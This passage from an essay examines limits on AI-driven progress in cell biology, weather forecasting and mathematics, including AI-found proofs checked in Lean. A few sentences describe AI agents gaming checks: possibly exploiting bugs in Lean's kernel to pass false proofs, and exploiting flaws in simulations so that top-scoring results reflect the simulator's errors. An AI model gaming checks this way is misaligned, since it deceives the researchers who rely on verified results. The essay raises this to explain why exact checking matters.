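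Models can probably do without data on most gene combinations. A billion cells would be enough to measure the effect of changing each gene on its own in 50 cell types, and adding those effects together gives a fair prediction for many pairs. In the leukaemia data, which covered 124 pairs, only about 4% of the effects clearly departed from the sum, although those pairs may not be typical. AlphaFold also learned from a minute fraction of all possible proteins. Sparse data are enough when the unmeasured cases follow the same rules as the measured ones, so whether cells share such rules matters more than the number of combinations.

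### Scale or context

Some people expect more data and computing to be enough. Markov Bio argues that biologists have limited themselves to models people can understand, and should instead use machine learning to control cells, even if no one can explain how the models work. Its essay proposes a scaling hypothesis, in which control improves predictably as data and computing grow. The main bottleneck would then be the capacity to run experiments on living systems that resemble patients.

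In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) makes a similar case. He borrows computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that AI advanced most when researchers stopped building in their own knowledge and relied on more computing power. Albergotti expects automated laboratories to run around the clock and find treatments by trial and error on an industrial scale. Because these experiments can run at the same time, the main limits would be money and equipment.

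AlphaFold and CellGemma both support this position, since neither needed a theory of its subject. The main argument against pooling is that a cell's response depends on its type, condition and surroundings, whereas a protein's sequence largely determines its shape wherever the protein is. Laboratories also use different methods, and much of the work on FlowState went into separating differences between laboratories from differences between cells.

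Arc's figures allow a rough estimate of how far pooling can go. Treat the real similarity of 0.55 as a correlation, and suppose that each line's response is the sum of a part common to all lines and a part of its own, which includes noise. The common part then accounts for 55% of the variation. If a model simply averages the responses measured in *k* other lines, the correlation between its prediction and the response in a new line is:

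correlation = 0.55 / √(0.55 + 0.45 / *k*)

With one other line this is 0.55, and with ten it is 0.71. However many lines are used, it cannot exceed √0.55, or about 0.74. Giving more weight to the lines that most resemble the new one could raise this limit somewhat. To go well beyond it, a model has to predict what is specific to the new cells.

How much is left to predict depends on how noisy the experiments are. If repeats of the same experiment had a correlation of 0.6, only 5% of the variation would be specific to the cell line, and current methods would be close to the best possible. If the correlation were 0.9, 35% would be specific to the cell line, and current methods would be missing a lot of biology.

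To decide between the two positions, researchers could train the same model on 10, 50 and 250 cell types, with data of equal quality, and test it on types unlike any of them. *VCBench* (2026), a benchmark for unfamiliar cells, already provides a way to measure similarity by comparing the cells' undisturbed gene activity. The score would measure how well the model predicts only the part of each response that differs from the average across cell types, as a share of how well a repeat of the experiment predicts it. If that share rose steadily, say from 10% to 25% to 40%, the supporters of scale would be right and progress would depend mainly on paying for more measurements. If it stayed near 10%, adding more data of the same kind would be largely a waste.

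A flat result could mean either that cells differ too much from one another or that researchers are measuring the wrong thing. Turbine describes RNA as only a "fingerprint" of a cell's internal state, which also depends on its proteins and on signals from neighbouring cells. Two cells with similar RNA could therefore respond differently for reasons that no amount of RNA data would reveal. Supporters of scale could reasonably ask to repeat the experiment with richer measurements, but these would cost more per cell and make the coverage problem worse.

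## Weather forecasting and the limit set by chaos

Biologists don't yet know how well a cell's response could ever be predicted. Weather forecasters know the equations that govern moving air, so they can estimate how far ahead a detailed forecast could ever reach, which they usually put at about two weeks. AI models have recently made forecasts more accurate with far less computing power, and two researchers have used one of these models to argue that the limit is at least twice as long.

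### What halving the error gains

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow exponentially until they make a forecast useless. The time this takes is the predictability limit. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, write it as:

useful forecast time = (1 / *λ*) × ln(*Δ* / *δ*)

Here *λ* is the growth rate, *δ* the starting error and *Δ* the largest error a user can tolerate. Each halving of *δ* extends the forecast by one doubling time, (ln 2) / *λ*.

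The MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated in 1972 that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days. At that rate, forecasting a year further ahead would require halving the measurement error about 122 times, which is hopeless in practice. But the formula sets no absolute limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

### Lorenz's stronger argument

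Lorenz had already published a more pessimistic argument in 1969. His central claim was that two slightly different states become completely different within a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error" (quoted in Palmer, 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*).

Air moves on many scales at once. A low-pressure system contains clouds, and each cloud contains smaller swirls. Forecast errors double faster for a cloud than for the whole system, and faster still for the swirls. They also spread to larger scales, from the swirls to the cloud to the whole system. Measuring finer detail removes the error at one scale but leaves errors at smaller scales, where they grow faster.

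Palmer, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, gives the calculation. In turbulent air, the typical speed of a swirl is proportional to the cube root of its size. The time it takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, so this time is proportional to size to the power of 2/3. Suppose an error needs about one turnover to spoil the motion at twice the scale. Each halving of scale then multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the largest scale has a time *T*, the total is:

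*T* × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = *T* / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 *T*

The table compares this with a system in which every halving of scale adds the same amount of time.

| Halvings of the smallest scale measured | Total time if each adds the same | Total time if each adds 0.63 times the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 *T* | 1.00 *T* |
| 1 | 2 *T* | 1.63 *T* |
| 2 | 3 *T* | 2.03 *T* |
| 3 | 4 *T* | 2.28 *T* |
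| 10 | 11 *T* | 2.69 *T* |
| No end | No limit | 2.70 *T* |

Each time the spacing between measurements is halved, more measurements must be added and the forecast is extended by less. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions takes eight times as many measurements, so ten halvings would take about a billion times as many. The last seven halvings would extend the forecast by less than a fifth.

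The series does not go on for ever, because viscosity smooths out the smallest swirls. Below that size the first formula applies again, so better measurements could in principle extend the forecast without limit. Valadão and colleagues show that this is unachievable in practice. With winds of 10 metres a second and turbulence on a scale of a kilometre, gaining even 100 seconds would require a starting error about 10^13,700 times smaller, and the random motion of molecules creates errors far larger than that. They also find that a real butterfly might have no effect, since viscosity can shrink a very small disturbance until it is lost in that molecular noise.

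A better objection is that the factor of 0.63 depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided between large and small motions. If energy falls off more steeply towards small scales, as it does for large weather systems, the turnover time is about the same at every scale and the series has no finite sum. The shallower pattern that Lorenz relied on holds only below a few hundred kilometres. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* gives a closely related point as the main objection to his model, namely that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for the shallower pattern. The smaller scales are enough to make the limit finite, but the figure of 2.7 is better treated as an illustration than as a measured property of the atmosphere.

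The argument is also not a proof. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the exact equations of fluid flow have such a finite limit, a question related to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

### Where two weeks came from

If the largest weather systems have a characteristic time of five days, the series adds up to 13.5 days, close to the famous two-week limit. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces that limit to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and others, although many people credit Lorenz's 1969 paper. The report relied on an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days, and so grew about sevenfold in two weeks.

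Lorenz's simple model then gave a limit of slightly more than two weeks by a different method. He also gave a reason to think that better instruments could not extend the limit much further. According to *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024), the usual account of his result is that motions smaller than 38 metres contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

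Neither calculation gives an exact limit. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but "says nothing about the rate of decay". Later estimates, from models with much more realistic storms, are somewhat longer. Vonich and Hakim (2025) list several in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. One group found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Others put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. The limit also varies with the weather, since some situations are much more stable than others.

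### Forecasting without the equations

A conventional forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and solves the equations of motion for each box. An AI model is instead a neural network trained on about 40 years of ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere. The network takes the weather at one moment and predicts it 6 to 24 hours later. To look further ahead, forecasters feed each prediction back into the network.

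Few experts expected forecasting from past data to work. Lorenz doubted that it could be skilful, and a 1994 estimate put the amount of data needed at 10³⁰ years. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks instead learn how weather changes from one moment to the next and can apply patterns seen in one region to another, so they do not need a near-identical day. As with the hardness proofs for protein folding, the estimate was about a method that the successful programs did not use.

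Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that its GraphCast model beat the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. DeepMind's later model, GenCast, produces many forecasts from the same starting point to show how likely each outcome is. GenCast beat the centre's equivalent system on 97% of 1,320 measures. The centre has run its own AI model, AIFS, operationally since early 2025, and *AICON* (2026) describes another operational global model.

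*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that trained AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than modern physics-based ones. Running large numbers of forecasts therefore takes little computing, but the AI models do not completely replace physics-based systems. They learned from data that such systems helped to produce, and they usually start each forecast from the same kind of data. They also do worse on weather unlike anything in their training. A 2026 study in *Science Advances* found that physics-based models were still better at forecasting record-breaking extremes.

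Forecast range has improved far less than forecast speed. Meteorologists often call a forecast useful while its anomaly correlation, which measures how closely the predicted departures from normal weather match the real ones, is at least 0.6. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a leading AI model, met that standard for 9.3 days, well short of the two-week limit.

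### Vonich and Hakim's 30-day forecasts

Vonich and Hakim wanted to know how long a forecast could stay accurate if it started from the best possible estimate of the atmosphere. They used GraphCast, a neural network, because it makes it easy to calculate how each number in the starting state affects the error many days later. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this up to 100 times for a two-day forecast, then extended the forecast by three days at a time and continued adjusting the starting state.

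They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, fitting each to the following 14 days. At day ten, the error was 86% lower on average than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and 77% lower in the worst case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than chance for 33.

Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find these starting states, so the results are not ordinary forecasts. They present them as evidence that a forecast from the right starting state can match the real weather for a month, which they argue should be impossible if small errors inevitably ruin every forecast within two weeks. They suspect that errors in small swirls affect large weather systems only weakly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had similarly argued that errors in the large-scale starting state may often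 be the limit on regional forecasts.

The adjustments also make some physical sense. They were about as large as normal measurement uncertainty, and on average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon data independently suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, so nearly all the benefit came from changes specific to each date.

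It is much less clear whether those changes corrected errors in the weather data or compensated for errors in the model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for errors in GraphCast.

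Vonich and Hakim's next experiment, reported in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthened that suspicion. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. Adding a set of corrections equal to about 0.25% of the model's parameters cut the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting state had. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a good fit alone whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

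They then allowed both kinds of adjustment, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast.

| Average reduction in error over ten days, from the adjusted starting state alone | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Any change that helps GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| Only changes that help both models | 31% | 21% |

The second row is probably closer to what better knowledge of the atmosphere would achieve, although both models learned from ERA5 and may share some of its errors. Vonich and Hakim also found that they could fit the weather more closely by correcting GraphCast separately for each day of the forecast, which makes overfitting more likely. They acknowledged that this "raises uncertainty" about reading their 30-day result as evidence of a longer natural limit.

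### The missing butterfly effect

Other researchers doubt that an AI model can test the limit. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting states, then repeated the experiment with differences 1,000 times smaller. These tiny differences grew very rapidly at first in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument requires, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

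Newer models have not clearly fixed this. Chen and colleagues examined four that each produce a range of possible forecasts, including GenCast and the European centre's AIFS-ENS. In all four, differences between the forecasts spread from small scales to large ones, but Chen and colleagues concluded that the models do not reproduce the rapid early growth well. Their evidence is limited, because they tested only one starting date and, at a scale of about 400 km, three of the models began with differences that were already as large as they could get. Only the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, began with much smaller differences, which should have grown quickly but did not.

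Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the cause is that ERA5 leaves out small, fast motions, so a network trained on it learns a smoother atmosphere than the real one. They tested this on a set of equations Lorenz devised in 1996, in which 8 slow variables stand for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones stand for small-scale motion. Networks trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. The same kind of network trained on complete data reproduced rapid error growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

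Pangu-Weather, which comes as four separate networks with different time steps, showed a similar pattern. As the step shortened from 24 hours to one, error growth became more like that of a physics-based model, and the length of the useful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the one-hour network has to run 24 times as often to cover the same period, which gives its own errors more chances to build up.

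Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict the weather backwards in time, and its predictions were useful up to 6.5 days into the past. Reversing the physical equations should fail almost immediately, because friction destroys information about earlier small-scale motion and reversing it makes tiny errors grow rapidly. The network succeeded only because it had learned a system smoother than the real atmosphere.

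The missing butterfly effect may be part of why AI models forecast so well. They learn the average influence of small motions on large ones without following each small motion and its errors. But this gap is a serious problem for Vonich and Hakim's argument, because a model that lacks the process thought to cause the limit would not show the limit even if it were real.

Vonich and Hakim's best defence is that they compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, including its small motions, and not with another run of GraphCast. This would be convincing if the starting states had come from measurements, but they were fitted to 32 days of weather, and the 27.5 days of useful skill fall within that period. Forecasts fitted to only 14 days stayed better than ordinary ones until nearly day 30, but a forecast steered close to the truth on day 14 would do well for a while afterwards, much like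 a new forecast started that day.

Running the adjusted starting states in a high-resolution physics-based model would be a better test. If the forecasts stayed useful for three or four weeks in that model too, that would be strong evidence against the two-week limit. If the improvement disappeared within days, the adjustments were probably specific to GraphCast. For now, the evidence for a 30-day limit is weak, though the two-week limit also rests on models and has not been proved.

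### How much further forecasts could reach

Even if Vonich and Hakim are right, finding such starting states in advance may be impossible. Small errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so in 27 days they grow about 130-million-fold. By the first formula, a forecast that could tolerate a 5°C error would have to start within about 0.00000004°C of the true temperature, which is far more precise than any network of instruments can measure.

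On the traditional estimates, useful forecasts could grow from 9.3 days to perhaps 15 or 17, which is 1.6 to 1.8 times as long. This fits Amodei's remark that even a very powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead. Forecasters have gained roughly one day of range per decade, and at that pace would need almost 60 years to reach 15 days. If AI made progress ten times faster, they could reach it in about six years, but they could gain very little more after that.

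The limit applies to a single detailed forecast. Averaging many forecasts from slightly different starting points cancels some of the random error, and Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that such ensembles have a range of about 23 days. People can also act on probabilities. Palmer describes relief agencies that decide in advance how likely a disaster must be before they send food, medicine and shelter, so they can act before a storm is certain to arrive. Because each AI forecast takes so little computing, forecasters can run many more of them to estimate the odds.

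## Mathematics, a field without laboratory experiments

A proof needs no new measurements, unlike a better weather forecast. Mathematicians do not wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, so the fixed time in their work is close to zero and nearly all the delay comes from thinking. Within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including several of the most famous. These are the fields where difficult theory should hold AI back if it could do so alone.

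### From April to November 2026

AI has improved at mathematics faster than even optimists expected. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. When the research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The writer Benjamin Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. He reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94% by September.

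The FrontierMath problems have known answers, so a high score does not prove that a model can do research. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that, as late as April, no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough, though some matched work in professional journals. Quanta Magazine (2026) dates the first historically significant AI proof to 20 May. It was a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

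| Date in 2026 | Result | Source of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | OpenAI |
| 1 August | Ten results on long-standing open problems | OpenAI |
| 6 October | 722 papers on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
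| 24 November | Exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 | OpenAI |

### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns by the school method takes *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² numbers in the answer, or *n*³ in all. For two-by-two grids that is eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven and some extra additions. A program can cut a large matrix into four blocks, apply Strassen's method to the blocks, and then do the same within each block. Doubling the size then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the number of steps grows as:

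*n*^(log₂ 7) ≈ *n*^2.81

Researchers spent the next half-century trying to lower that exponent.

| Method | Exponent | Increase in work when the size doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 times |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.376 | 5.19 times |
| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | 2.371 | 5.17 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

The exponent fell by less than 0.005 between 1990 and August 2026, and then by 0.12 in a single step. Seven weeks after that drop, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent cannot go below 2.25, although many researchers had expected it to reach 2 eventually.

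Proving a lower limit like this is much harder than finding a faster method, because the proof has to rule out every possible faster method, including ones nobody has thought of. Complexity theorist Bill Gasarch wrote that "it never occurred to me that 2.25 would be proven optimal". *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes his exact statement of the result, which is that any calculation that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides the entries needs at least *n*^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. The proof does not cover methods that work directly on the binary digits of the numbers, which might still be faster.

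### The permanent and the determinant

The letters VP and VNP stand for two classes of calculation, and the question was whether they are really the same. It comes down to two formulas that look almost identical. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second:

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For a larger grid, the determinant and the permanent each have one term for every way of choosing one number from each row and column. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. Because of the determinant's minus signs, adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged, so a program can turn every number below the diagonal into zero and then multiply the numbers on the diagonal. This takes roughly *n*³ steps for an *n*-by-*n* grid, or about 8,000 when *n* is 20. Adding rows this way changes the permanent, and the fastest known method for computing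 it takes about 2ⁿ steps, or about a million for the same grid.

In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic proved that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least this many steps, for some positive constant *c*:

2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

A fixed power of *n*, such as *n*⁵ or *n*¹⁰⁰, equals 2^(*k* × log *n*) for some number *k*. For any *k*, (log *n*)^(4/3) exceeds *k* × log *n* once *n* is large enough. Computing the permanent therefore takes more steps than any fixed power of *n*, unlike computing the determinant.

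The limit is still very loose. If *c* were 1, a grid with a million rows would need at least about 10¹⁶ steps, which is fewer than *n*³, while the best known method would take about 2^1,000,000. A better method could take almost any number of steps between the two.

Mathematicians had built a research programme around this problem using algebraic geometry, but Fortnow points out that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of it. The proof splits into two cases and settles one of them by diagonalisation, the old technique of constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

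### How the models found the proofs

Most of OpenAI's October results came from one internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

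The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved more human guidance. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. Larger numbers are less often prime, and the chance that a number near *x* is prime is about 1 / ln *x*. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *n*. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is never wrong by much more than √*n*. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker limit of about *n*^(7/8). For primes up to 10²⁴, the weaker limit allows an error of at most around 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the full hypothesis, ignoring smaller factors.

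Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) says that Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The proof itself was 17 million lines of code in the language Lean.

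### Checking 17 million lines

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the fundamental rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and it does not accept a skipped step, even an obvious-looking one that a human referee might allow. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author writes the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, and Lean confirms from the rules of arithmetic that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2 × (*a* + *b*).

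Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales proved in 1998 that nobody can stack equal spheres more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges, and he and his collaborators took until 2014 to finish a formal version. In September 2026 an Anthropic model formalised the 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on his own formal version, congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

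Every Lean proof must pass through a small program called the kernel, so an error elsewhere in the software cannot let a false proof through. But the kernel can have bugs, and AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls people worrying that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. He had never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he still wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

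A valid proof can also prove the wrong statement. Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), found that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For this reason, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests before anyone trusts AI-written code.

The Riemann proof passed verification within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library that experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the one in Mathlib, and several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

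### Why exact checking matters so much

Suppose a model's attempts at a hard proof succeed one time in a thousand. In 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

On average five attempts will succeed, and a perfect checker picks out exactly those five. Developers can then train the model on them, which raises its success rate on the next problem. If the checker accepted 1% of the bad attempts, it would pass about 50 false proofs along with the five real ones. Nine in ten of the accepted proofs would be wrong, and training on them would teach the model to produce false proofs that the checker accepts.

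In the terms used for drug research, checking a formal proof is a test with a predictive validity of 1, and it costs very little. Trying more candidates therefore helps much more than it does when the test is a mouse experiment.

Lean's role in finding the autumn proofs is less certain. More than half of OpenAI's October papers had no Lean code, so the model could evidently write good proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Exact feedback may have mattered more during training. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, too few to settle the question. The value of formal checking afterwards is clearer. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate.

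### Slow discovery and proved limits

Mathematical problems can be difficult in two ways. A proof can be hard to find, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was for 167 years, and more intelligence shortens the search. A calculation can also be hard to carry out, and a proof may show that no amount of intelligence will make it easier. A future AI a million times more capable will still need about *n*^2.25 steps to multiply large *n* × *n* matrices by ordinary arithmetic.

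AI has now proved several limits of this kind, but it has also overturned limits that experts had only conjectured.

| Problem | Belief or best method before October 2026 | What AI models or AI-assisted researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices | Many expected *n*² | *n*^2.25, and no fewer |
| Fourier transform, used to split signals into frequencies | *n* log *n*, unbeaten since the 1960s | About *n* × √(log *n*), and no fewer |
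| Finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero | *n*² conjectured to be the minimum | *n*^1.9992 is enough |
| 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle | Time conjectured to grow exponentially with *n* | Slightly less than exponential |
| Permanent | Conjectured to exceed every fixed power of *n* | Proved |

The Fourier result is in Aaronson (2026), *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. It applies to methods built from simple linear steps.

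The Unique Games Conjecture, which remains unproved, would imply another limit. It concerns systems of equations of the form *x* − *y* = *b*, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. According to the conjecture, if the clock has enough hours, finding values that satisfy just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some set of values satisfies 99%. If this is true, then for many optimisation problems no efficient method can guarantee a better approximation than existing methods do, unless NP-hard problems have efficient solutions.

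Nobody has yet proved that P does not equal NP, and experts disagree about how long the problem will last. In June 2026, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that a "huge chasm" separated Erdős's problems from the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved five months later. In December, he still did not expect to see P versus NP settled in his lifetime, because nobody has a technique that can handle every possible program. Algebraic methods of computing, like those covered by the VP ≠ VNP proof, may be much weaker than ordinary programs.

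Aaronson now thinks a proof is "not far". Fortnow's technical argument is good, but Aaronson had expected any proof that matrix multiplication needs more than *n*² steps to be nearly as hard as P versus NP. Experts have been poor judges this year of which problems are out of reach.

### Cost and failed attempts

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the roughly 234 full solutions. That is far less per solution than a mathematician's annual salary.

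Some problems cost much more to solve. In an earlier effort, OpenAI used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Money could therefore limit how many of the hardest problems AI attempts, though a few million dollars is cheap for a problem that generations of mathematicians failed to solve.

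The model also failed on about nine problems in ten. But it typically made only one attempt of a few hours at each of these, so the failures are weak evidence of what longer attempts or a later model could do.

### People are slower to understand

Human understanding is now far behind. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the proof's ideas.

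Other proofs have been easier to understand. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, at first found OpenAI's proof almost impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson, her husband, reports that she studied it with Khot and others, using GPT-6 Astra, and was giving talks on it by the end of October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had already worked through the weaker October result on the primes. Three computer scientists used GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster way of connecting points in a network, then checked and simplified the method themselves before publishing it.

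This lag slows further discovery only if people have to understand a proof before anyone can build on it. AI models can already build on results that people have not yet understood. For example, OpenAI's proof that no program can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. An unnoticed error could spread through later work, which makes formal checking more important. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

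Somebody also has to choose the questions. People had posed all the famous problems that AI solved this autumn, often after years of work to find the right formulation. Choosing questions could be a bottleneck, since even a model that proves any statement it receives still needs worthwhile statements to prove. The bottleneck may not last, because some systems can already formulate and prove modest conjectures, and nobody has shown that finding deeper ones requires something AI lacks.

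### What a theorem changes in practice

Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. Many of the improvements are tiny at realistic input sizes. For a list of a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is about 1.6% less than *n*², before counting overhead.

Matrix multiplication looks more promising, because it makes up most of the arithmetic in neural networks. For matrices with 10,000 rows, *n*^2.25 is a thousand times smaller than *n*³. But these formulas leave out a constant factor, which is often enormous in methods of this kind. If each step of the new method cost *C* times as much as a step of the school method, the new one would be faster only when:

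*n* > *C*^(4/3)

With a *C* of a trillion, that means matrices with more than 10¹⁶ rows, far too large for any computer to store.

A proof can also confirm something people already relied on. Programmers have long used fast tests for prime numbers that are almost always right, so they gain little from a proof that a similar test is always right. But Aaronson expects further new algorithms to break encryption systems now in use. He also thinks the ideas in the proofs will eventually have practical value, once people or AI models learn to apply them.

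### What carries over to physics and biology

Mathematics is strong evidence against the claim that difficult theory alone will keep progress slow. AI should similarly speed up the parts of other sciences that closely resemble mathematics. For example, a physicist who works out the consequences of an accepted equation, or a biologist who derives a statistical method, can check much of the result by calculation.

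Most scientific claims, however, do not follow from agreed assumptions. The Navier–Stokes result settles a question about the equations of fluid flow, but forecasters still have to measure current winds. Similarly, researchers can prove what a theory of disease implies, but they need experiments to find out whether the theory is true.

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect fields whose results a computer can verify to advance faster than others. Materials scientists, for example, can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but they have to make a material in the laboratory to confirm that it exists and behaves as predicted. Tomašev and colleagues argue that as ideas come to take almost no effort to produce, the backlog will shift to laboratory testing.

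Simulations can remove some bad ideas first, but they are much less reliable than Lean. AI agents are good at finding and exploiting flaws in a simulation, so the best-scoring results may be those that depend most on its errors. In the earlier example, a checker that wrongly accepted 1% of bad attempts let through far more bad proofs than good ones, and many tests in biology are far less accurate than that.

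## AI research as its own test

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and biology. Researchers do not have to wait for cells to grow, and they can often find out within seconds whether a program runs. But nobody can prove in advance that one neural network design will learn better than another, so researchers have to train both and compare them, which takes chips and time.

Allen and Greaves expected complexity to slow AI research as well as brain science. AI has since advanced very fast, and it now does part of the research itself. Each advance may be harder to find than the last, but it also makes AI better at finding the next one. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is larger.

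### Eighteen times as many researchers

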